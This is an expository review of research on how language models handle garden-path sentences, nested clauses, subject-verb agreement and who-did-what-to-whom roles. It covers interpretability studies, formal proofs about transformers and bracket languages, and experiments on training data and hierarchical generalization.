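Hanna and Mueller used interventions on two models, Pythia-70m and the larger Gemma 2 2B, to find out what pushes a model toward each reading of a garden-path sentence. A model's individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. For example, a unit in an earlier study responded to the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates.

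Hanna and Mueller therefore used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a layer's activity as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each autoencoder for Pythia had 32,768 features. A feature is more likely than a single unit to respond to one recognizable thing, such as the object of a verb.

Hanna and Mueller gave the models fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma next would make the bill the object of "signed", while "was" would make it the subject of a new clause. Both models favored the comma. For NP/S fragments such as "The guitarist knew the song", the models favored "was" over a full stop, so they did not favor the garden-path reading, in which the song is the object of "knew". Hanna and Mueller left out reduced relatives because Pythia gave both test continuations a low probability.

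They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change this preference. In Pythia, 65 features had a large enough effect in subject/object sentences and 155 in NP/S sentences, and the researchers labeled them by hand. Most were in the early layers and responded to a single word. One responded only to "the" and still affected the prediction, although that word doesn't help a reader work out whether the politician signed the bill.

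Features in later layers responded to grammatical roles. Some were active on objects and pushed toward the garden-path reading, while others were active on subjects and pushed against it. One feature was active wherever a subordinate clause could end. If the clause ends at "bill", the politician signed the bill, but if it ends at "signed", "the bill" belongs to the next clause.

To check these labels, Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and activated the end-of-clause features at "signed" instead. Pythia then preferred "was". In NP/S sentences, making the opposite changes to the subject and object features and turning off features for verbs like "knew" made it prefer a full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The interventions also worked in Gemma, and in Pythia on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each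 type.

These features are only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller measured how much of a model's preference remained when they kept the selected features and switched off most others. A score of 1 means the preference was unchanged. Pythia scored 0.20 on NP/S sentences and 3.48 on subject/object sentences, and Gemma scored 0.07 and 0.23. At 3.48, the selected features pushed the prediction much too far, probably because many features that favor the garden path were missing. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features for Pythia and thousands for Gemma, too many to label by hand.

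#### Both readings at once

When Pythia read ambiguous fragments, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. Both groups must therefore have been active together in at least some sentences, because the two averages could not both exceed half if Pythia had activated only one group in each sentence.

A probe supported the same conclusion. It estimated whether "the bill" was the object of "signed" or had no direct link to it, and gave both a fair amount of probability in every layer except the last, where the probe worked poorly. This behavior resembles that of the reader in Hale's theory and fits Oh and Linzen's suggestion that models keep track of several structures at once. Hanna and Mueller didn't test whether models recognize that a sentence is ambiguous, which they distinguish from representing both readings.

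#### When a question follows

Hanna and Mueller also asked what happens to these features when a question follows the complete sentence. They distinguished two ways a model could answer correctly. It could reuse the subject and object features from its first reading, which they call repair, or compute new grammatical features after the disambiguating word, which is reanalysis.

They found little sign of either in Gemma. The features that mattered for its answers overlapped with those that had mattered for its predictions by 0% for NP/S sentences and 0.2% for subject/object sentences. General "yes" and "no" features mostly drove its answers, and some of these were active on phrases such as "Of course".

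The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers ranked features by their effect on the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Half the questions had the answer "yes" and half "no", so a feature that helps with both kinds would raise the difference for one kind and lower it for the other. If the ranking pooled the two kinds, these effects could cancel out. Turning up the subject features and switching off the object features avoids this problem. This intervention should have improved Gemma's answers, but it changed them very little. Ding's later study of larger models also found that a garden path's effect on answers was largely unrelated to its effect on later predictions.

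In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) tracked how models interpret a sentence as it unfolds. They gave sentences chunk by chunk to GPT-2, Llama 2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa and asked comprehension questions. They also used probes to look for a change in the model's implied sentence structure, and examined which words received attention. Attention weights show where a model could be drawing information from, but strong attention to a word may not affect the model's answer, and the study included no interventions to test whether it did.

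### Continuations from larger models

Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, tested which reading models favor after the disambiguating words. They used 30 sentences like one that begins "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay" and ends "that the bill was fair". At first, "that he had arranged to pay" seems to be what the householder said. The words "that the bill" show that the clause instead identifies the builder as the one he had arranged to pay.

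The researchers cut off each sentence after "the bill" and had models from five families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, write 50 continuations. A continuation like "was fair" fits the correct reading, while "in two weeks" makes the bill the thing to pay and leaves the sentence without a main clause. A grammar program sorted the continuations and was right about 98 of the 100 the researchers checked.

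Larger models wrote fewer grammatical continuations. The trend was statistically significant (p < 0.005), but the test shuffled individual continuations among the models, so it didn't account for differences between models other than size, such as their training text. This probably made the trend look more certain than it is.

Cao and Schuler suspected that larger models were treating "that" as a typing error. They tested this with "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", which has no obvious grammatical ending. Larger models tended to continue as if "that" weren't there, for example with "to the landlord". Smaller models more often ignored the beginning and treated "the bill" as the subject of a new clause.

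This second result changes how the first should be interpreted. A small model that relies mainly on the last few words will continue "that the bill" correctly without resolving the ambiguity. A larger model also uses the earlier structure, and it treats "that" as a typing error because the word doesn't fit its parse of the sentence. This is wrong here but reasonable, since a stray "that" may well be more common on the internet than this kind of relative clause.

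Cao and Schuler conclude that their results challenge the view that models maintain explicit sentence structure. But in their second experiment, the larger models kept to the structure they had started with, which suggests something closer to the opposite for those models.

A third experiment tested the reading without a free continuation. In one sentence of the same form, David's father speaks to a builder whom David's mother had arranged to pay, and says that the bills were fair. The sentence ends with "and was proud of …". The next word should be "himself", not "herself", because the father is the one who is proud. Larger models again chose the correct word less often, but the trend was weak (p < 0.1), and the two Llama 2 models did about as well as the smaller GPT-2 and OPT models. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for newer and larger ones.

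### Models that see the whole sentence

GPT-2 has to predict "ran" from the words before it. BERT can also use the words after it, "into the woods". *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on 100 garden-path sentences, each paired with a similar sentence without the garden path.

The scores for left-to-right models are ordinary surprisal. For the other models, one word was hidden at a time, and its score is how improbable it was given the words on both sides. The table shows how much higher these scores were at the disambiguating word in subject/object sentences than in their controls.

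| Model | Sees later words | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | No | 6.50 |
| GPT-2 | No | 5.86 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 4.33 |
| BERT | Yes | 3.33 |
| DeBERTa | Yes | −0.15 |

The difference between the two groups was smaller for NP/S sentences, and for reduced relatives it was small and unreliable. Baitalik and Datta warn that the scores are on different scales, since a word is usually easier to guess from the words on both sides than from those on one side. A smaller increase in BERT's score therefore doesn't show that BERT understood the sentence better. The left-to-right group also has only two models, which are closely related, because the researchers excluded two Pythia models whose outputs failed their checks.

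The study also compared each model's internal activity for the two versions of a sentence. The difference was greatest in the early layers of the whole-sentence models and in deeper layers of GPT-2. The study calls this pattern and the later surprisal scores measures of "recovery", but neither shows whether a model ended up with the right reading. Surprisal could fall because the model had found the correct structure or because the following words were easy to predict.

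### Carrying number across a relative clause

Researchers have traced subject-verb agreement in more detail than any other part of sentence structure. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb should be "does", not "do", so the model has to match the verb to "athlete" rather than "managers". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) identified the features involved in such sentences. Some detect the subject's number when the model reads "athlete", and others detect the start of the relative clause at "that". At the end of the clause, attention brings the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.

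More than 85% of these features also belong to the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The model appears to handle both kinds of interruption in much the same way. For the inner verb, after "The athlete that the managers", the circuit resembles the one for a simple sentence, as expected, since "managers" comes right before its verb.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) identified a small circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters. The circuit has 18 neurons (single units) and one attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). Ten of the neurons respond to plural nouns when the model reads the subject. The attention head carries the subject's number to the position of the verb, and the other eight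 neurons adjust the probabilities of the verb forms.

The team used two quantities to measure how much the circuit matters. One is G, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the right verb form's probability and the wrong form's. For sentences that begin like "The key to the cabinet", G averaged 3.48, which makes the right form about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

- Necessity is the share of G that disappears when the circuit's activity is set to its average over many sentences. G fell to 0.76, so necessity was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%.
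- Sufficiency compares two changes. Replacing "key" with "keys" in the sentence itself moves G from 3.48 to −3.48. Copying only the circuit's activity from the "keys" sentence moved it to −2.29, which is 83% of the way.

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase and then tested it on others.

| Between the subject and its verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
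|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause without its own subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Various (sentences from Wikipedia) | 73% | 82% |

The circuit worked nearly as well on sentences containing a relative clause with its own subject (center embedding of depth 1) as on the sentences where the team had found it, but it failed when an adverb came before the verb. Within the attention head, a single direction out of 256 carried nearly all of the effect. This resembles the 2019 LSTM, in which single units held the subject's number until the verb.

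The LSTM could protect only one subject's number at a time, but a transformer needn't have this limit. It keeps separate activations for every word, so the same head can in principle copy the number of "managers" to one verb and the number of "athlete" to the next. The difficulty is choosing the right noun each time. The 18 neurons and the head explain how the number gets to the verb, but not how the head picks "athlete" over "managers".

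The circuit also changed during training. Pythia-1b reached 99.0% accuracy after about 2% of its training, when two other attention heads carried most of the number information. The head in the final circuit took over later, while accuracy stayed high and ended at 94.8%. The most important heads also changed during the training of ten versions of a smaller Pythia model. Two models with the same agreement score may therefore use different components, which a behavioral test cannot detect.

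None of these studies explains why GPT-2 and Chinchilla, without examples in the prompt, usually chose the wrong inner verb after openings like "The actors that the boy behind the daughters". Here a plural noun, "daughters", separates the singular inner subject, "boy", from its verb, while in the circuit studies the inner subject came right before its verb. Running the same interventions on these harder sentences, with and without a few examples, could show whether the examples help the head find the right noun.

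### Center embedding from layer to layer

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's activity as a whole instead of searching for particular components. A layer may represent each sentence with thousands of numbers, but these numbers don't vary independently. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activity varies from sentence to sentence.

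The team estimated the number of dimensions by comparing each sentence's distance from its nearest neighbor with its distance from the second nearest. The second neighbor is often much farther away than the first when there are few dimensions, but the two distances become almost equal as the number grows. In two dimensions, the second neighbor is typically 41% farther away, compared with about 3.5% in 20 dimensions.

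They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs such as these:

- The politicians advised the potters that were waiting. (right-branching)
- The potters that the politicians advised were waiting. (center-embedded)

The two sentences, one center-embedded and one right-branching, have the same words and nearly the same meaning. In the early layers, after some initial fluctuation, the center-embedded sentences had higher intrinsic dimension. The difference lasted until about the layers where intrinsic dimension peaks for ordinary text, which earlier work had linked to more abstract processing of language. The values then converged, and in four of the six models the right-branching sentences ended up higher.

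Baroni and colleagues suggest an explanation for the reversal. They measured activity only at the last word, "waiting", which is inside the relative clause in the right-branching sentence but in the main clause in the center-embedded one. In a separate comparison, sentences ending in a subordinate clause, such as "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting", also had a higher intrinsic dimension in later layers than the same clauses joined by "and".

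The early difference fits the idea that center embedding takes extra work, and the models also assigned the center-embedded sentences higher average surprisal. But intrinsic dimension describes a whole set of sentences, and we can't learn from it what the extra directions represent or whether a model misunderstood any particular sentence. These sentences also have depth 1, which people can read easily. A similar comparison at depths 2 and 3, with comprehension questions, would show whether intrinsic dimension rises where models begin to make mistakes.

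### Who did what to whom

A reader who understands a sentence knows who performed the action, whether the sentence is active or passive. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether models' internal activity reflects this. They compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with the passive version, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same grammar but swaps the roles.

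In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the internal activity for "The lawyer saved the author" was more similar to that for "The author saved the lawyer" than to that for "The author was saved by the lawyer", which means the same as the first sentence. The 117 people who rated the sentences judged the passive sentence to be more similar to the first.

#### A comparison with the brain

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, made a similar comparison with brain activity. The paper appeared in *eLife*, with a revised version in May 2026. They scanned 30 people with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, while each person read 108 sentences four times. The sentences came in six sets of 18, and those within a set used many of the same words in different roles. One set began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and included a version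 in which the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The most informative pairs were the 918 in which both sentences came from the same set, because differences in vocabulary explain little in those pairs. The table gives the correlations for these pairs, first with activity in the brain's language network and then with similarity ratings from a separate group of 502 people.

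| Representation of the sentence | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word meanings for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers matched brain activity better than a method that ignores word order but worse than the two methods that represent roles explicitly. The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The methods differed much less across all 5,778 pairs, since most of those pairs share few words and are easy to tell apart.

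The best correlation with brain activity was only 0.070, partly because data from individual brain scans are noisy. Surprisingly, people's own ratings were almost uncorrelated with the brain data. Fodor and colleagues suggest this is because comparing sentences side by side is a different task from reading them one at a time. A representation can agree well with people about what sentences mean and still match this measure of brain activity poorly.

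#### Weak or missing?

Neither study shows that the models lack information about roles, and Fodor and colleagues say so. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. The method that best matched the brain used GPT-4 to label each word's role, so a language model identified who did what well enough to improve the match.

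Measuring overall similarity is also a poor way to find one specific piece of information. In Pythia-1b, a single direction in one attention head carried most of the information about whether a subject was singular or plural. Changing one direction hardly affects a comparison based on thousands of values, yet in this case it determined which verb form the model gave a higher probability. A similarity comparison could miss information about agents just as easily.

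In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same agent. They used 1,200 sentences with 12 structures, such as "It was the milk that the man gave the woman", and tested the classifier on structures it hadn't seen. When it used the activity of whole layers, it was usually right less than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the best layer, which was in GPT-2, its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures.

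BERT's attention heads gave much better results than whole layers. Using only the attention between the main words, the classifier reached 79% with the best head, and did about as well on pairs with very different grammar as on pairs with similar grammar. In that head, verbs attended more to the agent than to the person acted on, in both active and passive sentences. The task was easier than with whole layers, though, because the researchers had already identified each sentence's subject, verb and objects.

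The information was therefore present in BERT, even though it had little influence on overall similarity. The study doesn't show whether BERT uses it, because the classifier is a kind of probe and the researchers didn't switch the head off to see what would change. Fodor and colleagues also left out subordinate clauses, so their sentences were much simpler than "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", where the dog is the agent of one verb and the object of another. Nobody has yet traced how a model keeps the dog's two roles apart.

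## What transformers can represent and what they learn

Computer scientists have also asked whether any setting of a transformer's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, would let it handle nested clauses. If no such setting exists, no amount of training would help, and even if one does, training might not find it.

### Sentences as brackets

The proofs use strings of brackets in place of sentences. In a Dyck language, every opening bracket has a later closing bracket of the same type, and pairs never cross. With round and curly brackets, ({}) is in the language and ({)} isn't. Miller and Chomsky's argument involves context-free grammars. Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed that simple operations can produce any language with such a grammar from a Dyck language.

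Matching brackets can represent subject-verb agreement in nested clauses. Each subject opens a bracket and each verb closes one, with round brackets for singular and curly brackets for plural. "The cats that the dog that the boys see chases meow" becomes {({})}. A stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its end, is enough to check that the brackets match.

| Word | Bracket | Stack afterward |
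|---|---|---|
| cats | { | { |
| dog | ( | { ( |
| boys | { | { ( { |
| see | } | { ( |
| chases | ) | { |
| meow | } | empty |

Each closing bracket matches the last one on the stack, and the stack ends empty, so the string passes. Without "chases", the curly bracket for "meow" would not match the round one on top of the stack, and the check would fail. If all three nouns were singular, the missing verb would show only at the end, when one bracket would remain on the stack. The sentence about the patient, the nurse and the clinic, which people accept with a verb missing, is an example.

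Three brackets are open at once after "boys", so the string has a bracket depth of 3. This is one more than the sentence's depth of 2 because the brackets also count the main clause. The brackets leave out much of what makes real sentences difficult, such as working out which nouns are subjects.

### Limits on unbounded nesting

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers have trouble with brackets in long enough strings. The strongest version of the proof assumes hard attention, in which each attention head attends only to the position with the highest score. In any such network, a small share of the symbols can be fixed so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other symbols, however long the string is.

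To apply this to brackets of a single type, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets, then fixes up to about a tenth more so that attention goes to the fixed symbols. The remaining symbols still decide whether the string balances, but the network's output depends on almost none of them, so the network must give the same answer to some balanced and some unbalanced strings.

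Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads over all positions. If the network's operations are smooth, replacing one of n symbols changes the final activity by an amount proportional to 1/n. Yet replacing one early bracket can change which closing bracket must come next, so in long strings the network cannot give the right one a much higher probability than the wrong one. It could still give the right one a slightly higher probability, so this version of the result does not limit accuracy.

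*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, describes a transformer that can generate brackets nested to unlimited depth if the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Unlimited depth is impossible with fixed precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that fixed-precision transformers can compute only what certain simple circuits can, and those circuits cannot match brackets in general.

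### Nesting up to a fixed depth

Real sentences rarely nest more than three levels deep. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) therefore studied bracket strings of any length nested at most D levels deep, and designed two networks that can process them.

One construction uses hard attention and has D + 1 layers. In each of the first D layers, every unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on the side where its partner should be. Matching pairs cancel, so the next layer can match the brackets around them. For {({})}, the first layer cancels the inner curly pair, the second the round pair and the third the outer curly pair. The fourth layer checks that no brackets remain unmatched.

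The other network uses soft attention and needs only two layers at any D. Its first layer counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing one as −1. It averages these values over the i symbols so far, which gives the current depth divided by i. Layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, helps turn this into a code for the depth alone. In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth, which is the last one on the stack. After {({}, for example, the depth is back to 2. The last opening bracket at depth 2 was round, so the next closing bracket must be round too, and "chases" must be singular.

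Both networks have to tell positions apart, so the precision of their numbers must grow with the logarithm of the string's length. This is a mild requirement, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 positions. The memory they use for each symbol in each layer grows only with the logarithm of the number of bracket types. A recurrent network has to hold the whole stack in a single hidden state, so its memory must also grow in proportion to D.

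Transformers have no built-in stack, but the two-layer network finds the end of the stack without one. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) argues, by contrast, that transformers struggle with nested logic and arithmetic because they lack stack-like behavior "by design".

These networks are consistent with Hahn's proof. In the proof, nesting gets deeper as the string gets longer, so a string of 1,000 symbols begins with 200 opening brackets. The networks of Yao and colleagues only have to handle nesting up to a depth chosen in advance. The two-layer network also uses layer normalization, which violates the proof's assumption that all operations are smooth.

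Neither result predicts that a transformer will fail at depth 2 or 3. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, one can construct a transformer that makes no errors, though it may need more layers, more attention heads or larger parameters as the maximum grows. The six-symbol string for a depth-2 sentence needs at most four layers, and the smallest GPT-2 has 12. A shortage of layers is therefore probably not why GPT-2 chose the wrong inner verb in sentences of depth 1.

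### Writing intermediate steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence. Each word it writes before answering gives it another pass through the layers, with the earlier results available as text. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much these extra passes add to what a transformer can compute on an input of length n.

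| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what circuits of a fixed depth can, with gates that take majority votes |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a device with a fixed, finite memory can, and possibly more |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including parsing with any context-free grammar |

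The two lower rows assume an idealized form of attention and a small change to layer normalization. The advantage of about n steps over none also depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proved that, with fixed precision, T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

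These theorems may not explain the gains from reasoning mode, such as Claude's on the deepest CenterBench sentences, because a two-layer network could in principle match seven subjects with seven verbs without written steps. Parsing a real sentence is harder than matching brackets, though, and the extra steps may help with that. Writing out the steps probably also lets a model replace one deep problem with several shallow ones that it has learned to solve.

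*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found this effect in 120 small transformers with 2 to 12 layers, trained to process nested plans with 48 subgoals each. The depth a model could handle in one call depended on the depth of its training plans, not its number of layers. Models succeeded again on deeper plans when these were split into calls no deeper than the training plans. Models trained to depth 2 needed about 21 calls for such a plan, and those trained to depth 8 needed four or five. The splitting followed a fixed rule, whereas a reasoning model has to work out how to divide a sentence without being given one.

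### What networks learn from brackets

Transformers can learn good solutions through training when the test strings are no deeper than the training strings. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 700 symbols, with eight bracket types and nesting up to 10 levels deep. The transformers still performed almost perfectly on strings up to twice as long with the same depth limit, but only if given each symbol's position as a single number that grew steadily along the string. Transformers that used either of the two standard ways of encoding position failed on the longer strings.

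Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* that marking the start of each string with a symbol helped transformers handle longer and more deeply nested strings. On long strings with two bracket types, accuracy was 58.8% with the symbol, and the network failed completely without it. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that a transformer trained on natural language also developed a circuit for nested brackets.

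In *Can the Transformer Learn Nested Recursion with Symbol Masking?*, Bernardy, Ek and Maraev (2021) tested whether transformers generalize to deeper nesting. They trained small BERT-like models on strings of ten bracket pairs, with five bracket types and a depth of at most 3, and tested them on strings that reached depth 9. In each test string, they hid one closing bracket and everything after it, and the model had to predict that bracket's type. Guessing would score 20%. The best model, with two layers and eight attention heads, scored 67.2%, and a model with eight layers and two heads scored 51.8%. These averages include shallow brackets in the deep strings, so they overstate how well the models handled the new depths.

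The models seemed to be counting brackets instead of tracking their order. They did best at the end of a string, where the one missing bracket had to be of the type with more opening than closing brackets. Training probably encouraged this, because it hid 15% of the closing brackets, or one or two per string, so counting would often have given the right answer. A model like GPT, which reads from left to right, can use this shortcut only near the end of a string. Bernardy and colleagues recommend such models for tasks with deeper nesting.

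Counting can't handle nesting in general. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) proves that C-RASP, a simple language for counting programs that transformers can run, can define correct nesting for one bracket type but not for two or more. With several types, it can only check that each type balances, so it would accept ({)}, where the brackets cross. Nested clauses with singular and plural subjects correspond to the two-type case, because each verb must agree with its own subject.

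#### Recurrent networks and nested agreement

Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, used an artificial language closer to English. It had five nouns and five verbs that agreed in number, plus adjectives as filler. They could vary the depth of nesting and the distance between words separately. They trained six kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and networks with a built-in stack, and tested them on up to ten nested subject-verb pairs.

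All six kinds of network handled longer distances than they had seen in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. Networks trained on more deeply nested sentences did better on deep tests but did not learn a rule that worked beyond their training. In deeply nested sentences, the LSTMs usually got the innermost verbs right and sometimes the outermost, but did poorly on those in the middle. Long-range and short-range number units would produce this pattern. Testing only the innermost verb can therefore make a network look much better at deep nesting than it is.

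### Center-embedded sentences in training data

A learner often sees sentences that fit more than one rule. "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" whether one moves the main clause's auxiliary verb ("does") to the front or moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The correct rule is called hierarchical because it depends on how the clauses fit together, and the other is called linear because it depends only on word order.

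In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied which of two rules a small transformer learns when both fit all its training questions. The models had six layers and a vocabulary of 72. They learned to form questions and to copy statements word for word, and the researchers varied the structure of the copied statements. For each dataset, the researchers trained 50 models with different starting weights and a different order of examples.

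Every model formed the familiar kind of question perfectly. None of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule without center-embedded statements to copy, even if the statements they copied had relative clauses at the end. When all the statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored the hierarchical rule.

Familiarity may explain part of this difference. All the test questions had a relative clause after the subject, a structure that models trained without center-embedded statements had never seen. Models trained only on right-branching statements scored about 25%, as if they were guessing. Making 1% of the statements center-embedded lowered the score to 0%, because the models then followed the linear rule consistently.

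Another task in the study gives better evidence. The models changed past-tense sentences into the present, so they had to choose between "smile" and "smiles". In training, the subject and the noun nearest the verb were always both singular or both plural, so the verb could agree with either one. Some sentences had a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinets are here", and others had a relative clause, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here".

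When only 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most models scored below chance on test sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", because they made the verb agree with the nearest noun. As the share of center-embedded sentences rose to 50%, most models learned to make the verb agree with the subject in both kinds of sentence. Familiarity with prepositional phrases can't explain the improvement, because all the models had it. Seeing more clauses in the middle of sentences also changed how the models handled prepositional phrases.

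Qin and colleagues suggest that center embedding forces a model to track several subjects and verbs, and that a hierarchical rule is an efficient way to do this. Their results complicate this explanation. Sentences whose two verbs share a subject, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", had a stronger effect on the tense task than sentences with two subjects, such as "The keys that the bear uses are on the table". The varying distance between subject and verb may matter more than the number of subjects.

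#### Why runs differ

When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the models varied in what they learned. With 10% of the statements right-branching and the rest center-embedded, some models ended up applying the hierarchical rule to every test question and others the linear rule. Many settled on neither, and their test accuracy swung up and down throughout training. Qin and colleagues measured these swings by the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 training steps apart. Each model with stable accuracy had settled on one of the two rules. All the models answered the familiar questions perfectly, so only the special test questions could distinguish the two rules.

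The variety of the statements also mattered. Models trained on fewer than 5 different center-embedded structures applied the hierarchical rule only to sentences similar to those they had seen. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and models reliably learned the hierarchical rule with 50 or more. Qin and colleagues caution that these results may not carry over to larger models or more varied tasks.

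#### The same idea in natural text

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* tested for a similar effect in models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture, each trained on two sets of 50 million tokens from Wikipedia. One model's first set contained many sentences with attractors or deep embedding, and its second set had none. It scored 61.5% on artificial agreement sentences, which is not far above chance, while a model trained without attractors or deep embedding in either set scored 56.0%.

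When the first set was in German, Russian or Japanese and the second in English, the gain shrank to 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gain disappeared even when both sets were in English if they used different codes for the same words. These models' knowledge of sentence structure seems to have been tied to particular words.

### Making models generalize to deeper nesting

Adding deeper examples to the training data is the most direct remedy for failures on deep nesting, but it can make a model worse in other ways. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), a small transformer learned brackets at depths 0 and 1 but failed from depth 2 onward. When trained on data with deeper examples, the same design reached depth 7 but no longer generalized to longer strings.

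Other researchers have changed the architecture so that the model runs the same layers several times. These looped transformers can do more steps in sequence without generating intermediate text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that looping can extend what a transformer computes, as writing out steps does. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), looped transformers learned to combine several facts in a chain and could then follow longer chains than they had seen in training, which ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers could not do. The study did not test nested sentences, which may make different demands.

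DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave neural networks a stack they can learn to use through ordinary training. One version tracks many possible sentence structures at once, and transformers with this version generalized best. On a question-forming task, one of the networks with a stack got the whole question right 32% of the time on average, while earlier networks trained only on plain sentences had typically scored 0%. The task tests which rule a network tends to learn, not whether it can handle deeper nesting, which the recurrent networks with stacks had failed to do in 2021.

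### Three explanations for a failure

When a model fails on a deeply nested sentence, its architecture may be incapable of the task, its training may not have taught it the task, or the prompt may not have brought out what it learned. To find out which, researchers can test which changes make the model succeed.

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Adding a few ordinary sentences to the prompt removed many of Chinchilla's errors, so the model must already have learned much of what it needed. GPT-4 also improved when given solved examples, but this is weaker evidence because the examples may have revealed the answer.

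If no prompt helps, researchers can train the same architecture on more deeply nested sentences. This worked for the small transformer that went from depth 1 to depth 7, so its architecture was not the obstacle. Lack of training is also a natural explanation for large models' errors, since deep nesting is rare in text. But a model that succeeds after such training may have learned only the depths it saw, so the test has to include sentences deeper than any in the training data.

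Showing that an architecture cannot represent a rule is much harder than showing that it can, because a failure after training could always be due to the wrong data or too little of it. Ruling this out takes a proof, and the proofs for transformers concern nesting of unlimited depth. Architecture can still matter at shallow depths by making some solutions easier to learn than others. The models of Qin and colleagues showed that an ordinary transformer can represent the hierarchical rule for questions, but a transformer with a built-in stack may be more likely to learn it.
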